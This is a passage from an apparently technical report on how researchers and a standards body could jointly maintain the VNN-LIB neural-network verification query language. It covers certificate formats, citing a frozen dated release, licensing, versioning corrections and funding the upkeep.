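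Assessors would be the main users of certificates, so they should help choose the certificate format. The format should change less often than the query language, because assessors may want to recheck a certificate ten years later. It would make sense to keep it in a separate document. VNN-COMP could first require certificates on a few benchmarks with small networks, so that developers find problems with the format before a standards body adopts it.

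### Researchers maintain it, a standards body cites it

The most promising arrangement is probably for researchers to keep developing VNN-LIB while a standards body cites one frozen release. The researchers can then correct and extend the language at their own pace, and assessors have a fixed text to work from.

Part of what this needs already exists in VNN-LIB's *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026), a permanent, numbered copy of the Agda formalisation, dated 28 April 2026. The standard document would also need a permanent, numbered copy, with a licence that allows a standards body to reprint it. The licence for *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) lets anyone distribute exact copies but forbids modified versions. Those terms would suit citing a fixed version well, since nobody could publish a slightly different "VNN-LIB 2.0".

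A version number alone would not identify the frozen text. SMT-LIB 2.6 had several releases, and a VNN-LIB query can give its version only as a number such as 2.0. If the researchers correct the document without changing that number, two assessors could interpret the same query under different rules. The standard should therefore cite a release date, and the evidence package should record it along with the ONNX opset.

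The two organisations also need to agree in advance on how to handle mistakes. The citation can stay as it is if a correction only fixes a typing error in an example, but if the correction changes the answer to any valid query, the researchers should give the format a new version number and tell the standards body. Assessors should then find out which of their accepted verdicts relied on the old meaning. Somebody has to be paid to do this work, even in years when no student is on the project, and the obvious source of funding is the companies that use the verdicts to get products approved.
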